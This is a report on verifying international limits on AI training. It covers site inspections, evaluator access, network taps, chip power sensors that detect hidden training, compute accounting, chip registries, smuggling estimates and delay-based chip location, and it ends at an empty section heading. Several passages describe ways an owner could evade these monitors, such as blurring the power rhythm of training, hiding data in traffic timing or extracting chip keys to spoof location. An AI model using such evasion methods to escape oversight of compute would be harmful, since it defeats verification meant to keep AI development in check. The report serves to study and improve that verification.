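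A route agreed in advance may bypass the room inspectors most need to see, and covers that hide secret cabling can also hide undeclared chips. Letting inspectors lift a few covers at random only partly solves this. If five of 50 covered racks hide undeclared chips and inspectors uncover five racks at random, they will miss all the hidden chips 58% of the time.

The draft's confidentiality rules also conflict with each other. Inspectors on a challenge inspection may pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives. An owner's secrets therefore stay confidential only if inspectors leave them out of their reports.

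Inspectors from a neutral country might make both sides more comfortable, but there may be too few of them. Inspections would require specialised knowledge of AI development, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The treaty's drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, most of whom presumably work for American or Chinese firms. An inspector who used to work for one of those firms may not seem neutral to its rivals.

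Military and intelligence agencies may not want any inspectors. For sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access, but it acknowledges that other owners might consider this unfair. Lighter checks would also make those sites the obvious place for a forbidden training run.

Governments may also fear that the register will serve as a list of targets. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so the register would mainly expose smaller ones. Visits would add details such as where power and cooling enter the building. This fear is hard to answer, because the draft's commentary justifies concentrating chips in declared facilities partly on the grounds that they would be easier to monitor and disable there. Another article authorises military action, as a last resort, against anyone developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty.

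An owner can refuse entry, though Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a violation. That would give owners a reason to cooperate, but the Verifier still wouldn't know whether an owner who refused was hiding a training run or an unrelated military secret. Governments have been slow to agree on inspections before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control agreements during the Cold War, and that the IAEA did not adopt its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding.

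### Who may enter in late 2026

AI companies' commitments in September and October 2026 concern their models and safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and will be able to watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. It has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay it directly. The two firms already have a business partnership, which conflicts with a recommendation from a group of evaluators that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

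The arrangement is voluntary, and the reported terms don't include a right to count chips or inspect data centres. Many developers also rent their chips, so full access to a developer's offices might not include access to the data centres where it trains its models.

AI companies' negotiations with independent evaluators have raised some of the same objections as site inspections. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. The measures under discussion include having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions, and by 8 October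 its talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports, but its standard practice is to redact confidential information. If American companies find it this hard to agree on terms with evaluators they chose themselves, inspectors from a rival state can expect much greater resistance.

The accord signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. Its signatories pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who will assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge doesn't give the government or the auditor a right to inspect chips or data centres. The signatories are executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. No one from Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI computing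 power, signed, so the accord would leave out many of the largest data centres even if it were read to allow inspections.

The planned "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China gives neither country access to the other's chips or data centres, beyond the authority the US government already claims over exported American chips.

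## Can instruments at a facility replace trust in its chips?

Inspectors can count 100,000 chips without learning what any of them computed. The chips' own logs could provide that information, but only if their security features can withstand tampering by an owner who has physical possession of the chips. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that observe the chips from outside. Network taps copy the data that chips send to each other or to the outside world. Sensors measure physical by-products of computing, such as power draw, heat and electromagnetic emissions.

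The RAND working paper compares these devices with features built into the chip:

| | Features in the chip | Network taps | Power and other sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What they reveal** | The chip's code and data | Data passing between machines | Physical traces of the work |
| **Use with existing chips** | Possible only if the chips are secure enough | Possible for some versions, while the strongest need redesigned hardware next to the chip | Possible |
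| **Main unsolved problem** | Security against the owner and the supplier | Showing that the traffic came only from the declared work | Predicting how fast the declared work should run and how much power it should use |

External devices have to infer what a chip is doing, which leaves more room for error and evasion. But engineers can design them purely for security. They may also spare owners from replacing insecure chips, which would cost $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues expect a determined owner to be able to get around both kinds of technology until there is much more research.

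### Taps at the site boundary

In the research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (last updated April 2026), Cankaya recommends starting with the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Instructions to the chips and results from them normally have to pass through these cables. A tap there would compute a hash of each piece of traffic and send only the hashes to the Verifier. The owner would keep the original data and produce any part that the Verifier later asked to check. Germany's stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to record trading traffic.

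The note estimates that 256 chips serving a language model generate about 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At 250 bytes per token, most of it formatting, this comes to 0.77 gigabits per second. A site with 200,000 chips would therefore send out about 600 gigabits per second. To allow for other traffic, the note multiplies this figure by 100 and prices the necessary equipment:

- 150 programmable chips to read and hash the data, at $5,000 each, cost $750,000.
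- 300 optical transceivers, at $450 each, cost $135,000.

The total of $885,000 is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on Colossus 1, a data centre with 200,000 chips. That total covers only parts, so the owner or the Verifier would also have to pay to install them and guard the cables. The hundredfold margin is a guess, because Cankaya had no data on the mix of traffic at a real site.

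The tap has to account for nearly all the data that leaves the site. Some details of network traffic, such as exact timing, don't follow from the declared work and could carry hidden data. Strict formatting rules and a device that rewrites these details might limit the hidden flow to around 100 bits per second, by the note's rough estimate. Sending out a stolen or secretly trained model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 5,000 years at that rate, compared with 58 days at 3.2 megabits per second. Cankaya calls the real size of this hidden channel the most important unknown in judging whether boundary taps are enough on their own.

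### Why taps inside the site are harder

A boundary tap can miss a training run that uses data already at the site and leaves its results there. Taps on the storage network could detect when training data is loaded and checkpoints are saved. Taps between racks could capture the weight updates that chips exchange during training.

The first obstacle is the volume of this internal traffic. In the note's example, the links from one group of 256 chips to other groups can carry 204.8 terabits per second, over 250,000 times as much as the text those chips would serve to users. That is too much to store, so the Verifier would record a random sample, perhaps 0.01%. Cankaya argues that a small sample can be informative because a captured slice of corrections is practically unique to one computation.

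The taps also must not slow the chips. On fibre-optic links, a passive splitter can divert 5 or 10% of the light without adding a delay. But many links have little light to spare, and some would need new transceivers first. Inside a rack, the links are often copper, which a passive device can't split. Tapping copper would require help from the makers of switches or signal-boosting chips, and according to the note, preparation would likely take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

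As racks and groups of chips grow, more training traffic stays on links that are hard to tap. Google connects over 9,000 of its TPU chips in a single pod, so a tap between pods would miss a training run that fits inside one.

The note puts the cost of tapping the optical links between chips at 0.2 to 1.5% of the data centre's cost, or $19 million to $140 million for a site like Colossus 1. Worldwide coverage would take about 390,000 optical switches to select which links to sample, and manufacturers made only about 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya therefore proposes installing boundary taps first, then storage taps, and eventually taps between chips.

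### Compute accounting

Compute accounting needs less detailed evidence than identifying every job does. The Verifier estimates how much work a site could have done and subtracts the work it has confirmed. Baker and colleagues would base the estimate on sensors outside the chips rather than on the chips' own counters.

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and the Verifier wants to account for a full year of computation. It estimates that the chips run at 40% of Shavit's round figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, averaged over busy and idle periods. After re-running samples, it accepts that the owner's declared training and serving took 1.20 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The right-hand column shows the same site if the chips actually run at 44%, so that the Verifier's estimate is about 10% too low.

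| | Verifier's estimate: 40% | Actual rate: 44% |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-days in the year | 36.5 million | 36.5 million |
| FLOP per chip-day | 3.46 × 10¹⁹ | 3.80 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total the site could do | 1.26 × 10²⁷ | 1.39 × 10²⁷ |
| Declared and confirmed | 1.20 × 10²⁷ | 1.20 × 10²⁷ |
| Unexplained | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

The error adds 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP to what the owner could hide, nearly the 1.27 × 10²⁶ that Shavit lists for a model with a trillion weights. That is enough for 12 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, and four sites with the same error could together complete one run of 5 × 10²⁶. To keep the error at this one site below 10²⁵ FLOP, the Verifier would have to know the rate to within 0.8%. Keeping it below 10²⁴ FLOP would require knowing the rate to within 0.08%, which seems unrealistic because the rate changes with every improvement in software.

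The owner has a reason to make its declared work look inefficient, since this would explain why the chips were busy for so long. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for three signs of hidden work: declared jobs that take longer than they should, chips that use more power than those jobs need, and physical measurements that don't match the declared jobs. All three require a good prediction of how efficiently a job can run on a given cluster, which the paper lists as an open research problem. Re-running a sample of the declared work on a small cluster helps, but it won't reproduce the delays that arise when 100,000 chips communicate.

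Power readings are more useful when the Verifier can repeat the declared work and measure how much power it needs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that, in related research, this sharply tightens the upper bound on how much computing could be hidden.

### The 2026 reference design

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most complete proposal for combining such instruments. It assumes that the Prover and the Verifier are rival states, each with its companies on its side, and that neither will trust a processor the other supplies.

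The system would work as follows:

1. Network taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. The owner keeps the underlying data.
2. An optical splitter gives both parties the same stream of hashes. The owner recomputes them to make sure that the taps are sending nothing else.
3. The owner writes a manifest that explains which hashes belong to which job.
4. The Verifier picks hashes at random. The owner loads the matching data into an auditing room inside its own facility.
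5. The owner, the Verifier and a third party each have a small cluster in that room. All three clusters check the data against the hashes, re-run the job and test it against the agreed rules.
6. The room releases a result only if the clusters agree. Both parties receive the same result.

Confidential data never leave the facility, even in encrypted form. Outside the facility, the Verifier sees hashes and a minimal verdict, such as a list of the hashes that failed. The owner passes all outgoing signals through its own equipment, which removes any information the Verifier's device may have hidden in the light or its timing. A splitter then lets the Verifier check that this equipment hasn't changed the message.

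The Verifier could optionally also test a machine's memory by filling it with random data and requesting randomly chosen parts within a strict time limit. If the owner had kept some memory free for other work, the machine would have to fetch part of the data from elsewhere and would respond late. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

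According to the draft, all this could be added to existing AI hardware within weeks or months, using parts already on the market. The target cost is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The claim is plausible for splitters and basic taps, but less so for the whole system. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic, but it runs on a reprogrammable switch. Cankaya wants a version with fixed circuits, which nobody has made yet.

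The re-runs must also reproduce the original results exactly, because small unexplained differences could hide data. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction for Qwen3 4B, a model with about four billion weights, using an emulator that isn't yet optimised for speed. The owner would have to record details such as how many requests the chips processed together.

Several parts of the problem are outside the draft's scope:

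- It doesn't specify how to install the equipment securely or protect it from the factory onwards.
- It leaves open how the parties should investigate a mismatch, which could come from cheating, a software bug or a random hardware error.
- It doesn't search for data centres that the owner has kept secret.

Cankaya also expects that a total of training FLOP will not be enough for the agreements he has in mind, which would restrict how models are built and used. His taps are meant to provide evidence about each computation. A Verifier may not need that much evidence to check a limit on training compute alone, but it would help confirm the declared work in compute accounting.

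The system as a whole is still being designed. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has assessed network-tap technologies and run early experiments on wiping memory. The April note calls for a small pilot at a site that only serves models. Cankaya thinks the pilot could use off-the-shelf components.

### Measuring what a chip is doing

Tests of power sensors are further along. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* could cite only workload classifiers that assume the owner cooperates. Since then, several studies have tested whether training can be detected when the owner disguises it.

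Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. The 930 recordings, each five seconds long, covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. The optimizer step, when the chip updates the model's weights, was especially easy to recognise.

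In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the readings that chips report about themselves, such as power use and memory activity. They collected over 100 hours of data on 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 serving workloads, and 19 workloads unrelated to AI. Kimpson reports an accuracy of 98% across nine types of chip. However, Gargiulo points out that an owner may be able to fake such readings because they come from the chip and its software.

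Both classifiers did worse on disguises they hadn't been trained on. Detection of one such disguise, which mixes a lightweight form of fine-tuning with other work, fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo's. There, a second test for individual optimizer steps raised detection to at least 98%.

Kimpson's detector learned what the declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and raised an alarm for anything else. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of serving, with a median delay of three seconds.

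The results come from a single chip and a model with 168 million weights. The continuous monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. If 100,000 chips each raised false alarms at that rate, the Verifier would receive about 11,000 an hour. It could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at once, which a large training run should cause, but Kimpson didn't test this.

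The detector also depends on recordings of declared work, which the Verifier has to make on the owner's chips. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one of the disguised runs completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. The Verifier would have to supervise the recordings and occasionally run known training jobs like the ones it wants to catch, to check that the alarm still works.

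### Measuring a whole site

A single power meter on a site's supply would be much simpler to install than a sensor on each of 100,000 chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether such a meter could detect training. Large training runs alternate between calculating, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less. This cycle repeats about once a second across all the chips, so the site's power draw rises and falls with it. Serving has no such steady rhythm, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

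The method follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down, and needs only two readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Testing every five-minute period would therefore produce about three false alarms a day at each site.

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of disguising training. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of work per step so much that the rhythm blurred. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87% of the runs over a full day, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, this disguise also required 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same result. An owner might accept this for one important model, though other checks would have more time to detect the longer run.

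All the site-level power data came from simulation, not a real cluster, and the simulation left out batteries large enough to smooth the site's power draw completely. The smallest runs tested used 20% of the site's computing load. A run on 10% of the chips, the size that escaped the accounting example above, would be below that range. The meter can also misclassify other machinery with a similar rhythm as training.

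| Study | What it measured | Detection without disguise | Detection with the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo | Current of one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with a second test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Telemetry from nine types of chip | 98% accuracy | 43% |
| Kimpson | Current of one H200 | 100% of windows | At least 99.9% of windows |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a site | At least 96% of five-minute periods | 27% of five-minute periods, or 87% of day-long runs |

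The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different disguises and different definitions of success.

### Reinforcement learning looks like serving

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers that it generates and a program scores. Generating those answers is essentially the same work as serving users. Gargiulo and Kimpson count a recording as training only if it contains a complete optimizer step, so a chip that spends all day generating answers for a training run would count as serving.

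Suppose a hidden run uses 10,000 chips, of which 8,000 generate answers and 2,000 update the weights. Even a perfect detector of optimizer steps would find only the 2,000. If the 8,000 are at another site, that site may appear to be serving customers. The site-level meter has a similar weakness, since chips that generate answers independently aren't synchronized. Kimpson and colleagues study only training in which all the chips are synchronized.

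*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests recognising frontier training by the number of chips, their steady use near top speed, and characteristic patterns of communication between them. These signs fit older forms of training better than runs that spend much of their time generating text.

Network taps might detect training that power sensors miss, because answers for users leave the site, while answers for training can stay inside. If a site's chips could have generated ten billion tokens in a day and only two billion left, the owner would have to explain the difference. It might have a good explanation, such as internal use or a model that writes long private reasoning before each short answer. The Verifier could also use taps on the internal network to check how often the chips receive new weights. A company may serve the same weights for weeks,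 whereas chips in reinforcement learning regularly receive updated ones. None of the four studies tested network taps; they measured power and chip telemetry.

An agreement would also need to say whether compute spent generating answers counts towards a training limit. If it does, the Verifier has to identify all 10,000 chips in the example.

### Limiting the links between chips

A Verifier could avoid some of these problems by making large-scale training impractical at sites that are supposed to serve users. The owner would divide the chips into groups with fast internal links and accept a low limit on the data passing between groups. Inspectors would check the cables, and a tap would measure the volume of traffic without interpreting it.

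The limit could be very low. A group of 256 chips needs about 0.77 gigabits per second to serve text, so a limit of one gigabit per second would leave most serving unaffected. But if a model with a trillion 16-bit weights were trained across several groups, sending one full set of corrections at that limit would take 4.4 hours, and sending them all over a run of 100,000 steps would take about 51 years.

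The owner could have the groups exchange corrections less often. If they did so once every 500 steps, the same run would need about 37 days of communication. Training this way is less efficient, but the limit would no longer prevent it. The limit also affects reinforcement learning less, because groups that only generate answers can send them back as text. Each trillion-weight update would still take 4.4 hours to reach a group.

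The limit also does not constrain training inside one group. At Shavit's rate, 256 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 45 days but would need 62 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶. A pod of 9,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, would take about 280 days for the larger run. Bandwidth limits therefore work best with high compute thresholds and small groups. They would also prevent legitimate large training runs, so a company would need separate, more closely monitored sites for those.

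### Trust in the instruments

Instruments reduce the need to trust AI chips, but both sides then have to trust the instruments. Scans, random teardowns and tamper-evident enclosures can help build that trust, as they can for other monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues also suggest that all parties use the same simple, openly published designs, that the owner restrict what the instruments can transmit, and that the Verifier control the instruments' supply chain.

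Cankaya's design is meant to limit how much hardware both sides must trust. Each side trusts its own processors, and the shared parts are simple optical components that both can examine under a microscope. He argues that this is more realistic than building a processor that rival states both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried to do that for three decades and, by his account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

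Each instrument also rests on assumptions about the site around it:

| Instrument | Assumptions that may fail |
|---|---|
| Boundary tap | All data pass through it, and permitted traffic has little room for hidden messages |
| Taps between racks | A large run has to use the tapped links |
| Current sensor on a chip | It measures the whole power supply, and its reference recordings contain only declared work |
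| Power meter for a site | Training has a regular rhythm, and no battery smooths it out |
| Compute accounting | The Verifier knows how fast the chips really work |
| Bandwidth limit | No unknown cable connects the groups, and no single group is large enough for a forbidden run |

Kimpson's own probe, for example, missed the current that the chip draws through its slot on the circuit board.

These assumptions differ enough that combining instruments should help. For example, a battery can hide the rhythm of training from a power meter, but not the traffic between racks. But nearly all the instruments depend on people who can enter the building to check the cables, sensors and seals. These people are also needed to investigate alarms. Kimpson's detector shows only that a chip did something undeclared, and it reacted to ordinary non-AI computing just as it did to training.

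## What if chips or facilities are missing from the list?

Random samples, site visits and instruments do not cover chips or buildings that are missing from the Verifier's lists.

Koopmanschap and Barten can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They think much of the other 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They use this number as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The real maximum is presumably much lower, since one owner is unlikely to hold all the missing chips. But breaking a limit wouldn't take many of them. At the speed of an H100, 20,000 chips (2% of the missing million) would reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months.

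### How a chip directory would work

Supply-chain monitoring is the third part of Shavit's framework, after the logs and training transcripts. Countries that produce AI chips would account for each one, so that no owner could secretly build up a large stock and understate it to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart describe the basic approach as locating every chip once, either through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping it under observation.

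For new chips, a directory could follow five stages:

1. **Factory.** Inspectors count the silicon wafers that enter production. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 65 chips the size of an H100, which puts a ceiling on output. The factory then has to account for the chips that failed its tests. If it processes 10,000 wafers and understates its success rate by five percentage points, about 32,500 working chips vanish from the record. Inspectors would therefore need to see the test results and the rejected chips.
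2. **Packaging.** Another production line joins each chip to its high-speed memory. Deliveries of memory provide a second, independent count. The chip's burned-in serial number can enter the directory here.
3. **First sale.** The chipmaker reports the buyer and, in stricter versions, the destination.
4. **Resale or relocation.** The seller and the buyer both report the transfer, and the seller stays responsible until the buyer confirms receipt.
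5. **Destruction.** The owner hands over the remains. Without this step, an owner could report working chips as scrap, which is why the draft treaty of November 2025 counts a broken chip as a working one until its destruction is certified.

The first two stages are practical because few companies can make advanced chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made over 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors as of 2023. Watching one company's production lines would therefore cover most new AI chips. Finding the same chips after they are sold would mean searching data centres on several continents.

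But an accurate count at the factory doesn't guarantee a complete directory. The CSIS paper also reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made, but it did not know who would end up with them. The third and fourth stages require someone to investigate the buyers, which a Verifier can't do by watching a production line.

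### What Chinese production changes

A directory based on TSMC's records would miss chips made in China, though so far there are few of them. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with about 6.89 million for the United States. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked remarks by Liang Wenfeng, who heads the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, and he expected the shortage to last at least three years. The article puts Huawei's expected capacity for the year at 750,000 chips.

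One or two per cent of American production is still a lot of compute relative to a fixed limit. Even if a B300 were no faster than an H100, 62,000 of them could complete nearly four runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore have to include inspections of Chinese chip factories as well, and China would probably demand equal access to the factories that supply American companies.

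Delay makes the task harder. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls help verification by concentrating AI chips in a few countries, so fewer governments have to take part. But the same controls give China a strong reason to expand its own production, and each year without a directory, China makes more chips that nobody outside the country has counted.

### How many chips are already missing

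Estimates of smuggling differ greatly, partly because they measure different things. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company records. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had also bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each.

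Other estimates are far higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of US Senator Mike Rounds refers to at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

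| Evidence | Value | Number of chips at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments in trade records, 2023–2025 (C4ADS) | $13.4 million | About 450 |
| Eight smuggling networks (Rounds's office) | Over $800 million | Over 27,000 |
| Three months of smuggling (Financial Times) | $1 billion | About 33,000 |

The conversion is crude, because smugglers often sell whole servers and charge more than the official price. The totals may also overlap. Still, the C4ADS figure is best read as a minimum, since a search of trade records for Nvidia chips misses mislabeled shipments. The criminal cases suggest larger quantities. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the US charges against the three men linked to Super Micro concern chips worth billions of dollars. Nvidia, however, called the known diversion "insignificant" in a statement quoted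 in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), and compared it to a drop in the ocean of computing power China already has.

Both sides could be right, because about 33,000 chips are less than 0.2% of the 20.2 million in the world but could complete two runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

Most chips missing from a future register will be missing because their owners bought them before it existed. Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate some of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold. He concluded that his system could not detect training runs small enough to be done on these chips or, less efficiently, on ordinary graphics cards. The stock has since grown to many millions of chips, but a few large companies own most of them and could declare them fairly quickly.

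Older chips will become a smaller share of the world's computing power. If a register had begun at the end of 2025 and total computing power kept growing 2.6 times a year, unregistered chips from before that date could make up at most 6% of the total three years later. This helps an agreement whose limit rises with the frontier, but does little for one with a fixed limit, because the old chips can perform as many FLOP as before until they wear out. If 1% of the stock at the end of 2025 stayed hidden, those 200,000 H100-equivalents could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

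A complete register can also mislead if it doesn't show who is using the chips. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, thinks the Chinese model Kimi was almost certainly trained on Blackwell chips either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. If they were used remotely, every chip could have been where a register listed it. The US Commerce Department said on 17 November 2026 that it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries whose data centres Chinese companies have used for training, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

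### Finding an undeclared data centre

A list of facilities would begin with the owners' declarations. A government checking its own territory could compare these with electricity companies' records of large connections, building permits from planning offices, and delivery records from makers of transformers and cooling equipment. A foreign Verifier may have none of these records. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore group detection methods by how much the suspected state must allow. Some work from outside the state, some require access to its airspace, and others depend on its electricity companies.

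Satellite images are the main source of evidence that needs no permission. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how its researchers look for the huge chillers that keep chips from overheating, then combine the images with permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity. Infrared images can also help show that a building is in use, because nearly all the electricity chips consume turns into heat.

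The largest sites are hard to miss. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs as much electricity as the population of Seattle and more land than 450 soccer fields, and that building it takes a few thousand workers about two years. A Verifier would have many chances to notice such a project before its chips started running.

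404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many data centres below 100 megawatts are less likely to be reported but could add up to a significant amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for reliable detection by satellite much lower, at about 10 megawatts. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Epoch AI is compiling a public catalogue partly from published documents, while an intelligence agency can use better images and search one country systematically.

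Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold also assumes that the owner makes no attempt to hide the site. If it does, they think that nobody can fully rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing the larger one would be difficult. They note that the true limit depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining all their methods, which public information doesn't reveal. The table uses their estimate of about one kilowatt per chip and Shavit's speed for an H100:

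| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 116 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 12 days | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 28 hours | 58 days |
| 1 million | 1,000 MW | 3 hours | 6 days |

If training runs are limited to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an owner who wants to exceed the limit at a single site needs either years or a site large enough that satellites have a good chance of finding it. An owner could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP within four months using 1,000 chips, which fit into an ordinary commercial building.

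An owner might also build a data centre somewhere unusual, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train frontier models there and whether heat, sound or images would reveal the site. When work on the paper began, nobody had seriously investigated how detectable such data centres are.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence can reveal things that satellites can't. Baker and colleagues think states could use these forms of verification soonest, because they need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows had a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it (an invented figure), and 2,000 people knew for two years, the chance of at least one report would be 98%. If only 100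 people knew over the same period, it would be 18%. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful against large projects, as satellites are. But even at a large secret site, many of the construction workers wouldn't know what the building was for.

The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, protect them from retaliation, and require an investigation of credible reports within 60 days. These protections depend on American courts. An engineer who reports his own government's secret project would need somewhere safe to go, and perhaps a way to get his family out.

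Intelligence agencies can search without another state's consent, but Baker and colleagues note that third parties can't easily check the agencies' findings. A government that accuses another on the basis of secret intelligence may have to choose between revealing its source and not being believed. Inspectors could settle the matter if they can enter the suspected site.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its signal

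Once a chip is in a directory, the Verifier can check remotely whether it is near its listed location. The check uses "landmark servers", which are computers in known locations. A server sends the chip a fresh message, the chip signs it with its private key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time.

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply to a server sets a maximum distance between them. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometres. Suppose a chip is registered in southern Malaysia and replies to a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds. It is at most 800 kilometres from the server, or 1,200 if part of the route used radio links, which are faster than fibre. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the chip can't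 be there.

A slow reply from a chip shows much less about its location than a fast one. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip may be 4,000 kilometres away, or it may be next door on a slow connection. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive earlier than physics allows, so a fast reply can rule out that the chip is farther away than claimed. It can't show that the chip is in a particular building. Using several servers narrows down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

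Signal delay is usually enough to distinguish countries that are far apart, but it is less reliable near borders. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so 1.5 milliseconds of unexplained delay is enough to make it unclear whether a chip is in Vietnam or China.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that software alone could verify the location of existing types of chip, and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The publication *Transformer* reports a successful demonstration on H100s. According to Infobae, a September 2026 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found this approach to be the cheapest option in the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress.

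The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* calls location technologies brittle and untested at scale, and says that owners can easily spoof methods that rely on the chip's own report of its position or on the layout of the network. Measuring delay avoids relying on the chip's own report, but the reply proves only that the chip's key is near the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner who extracts the key could answer from somewhere the chip is not, so against a state the check is no stronger than the chip's physical security.

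The method also requires the chip to be switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and suggest using it to decide when to order a video check or a visit. Data centres that allow no outside connections could not use it. Elsewhere, a missing response is informative only if the Verifier knows which chips should respond, so IAPS recommends combining the method with a central chip registry.

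### Nvidia's location software

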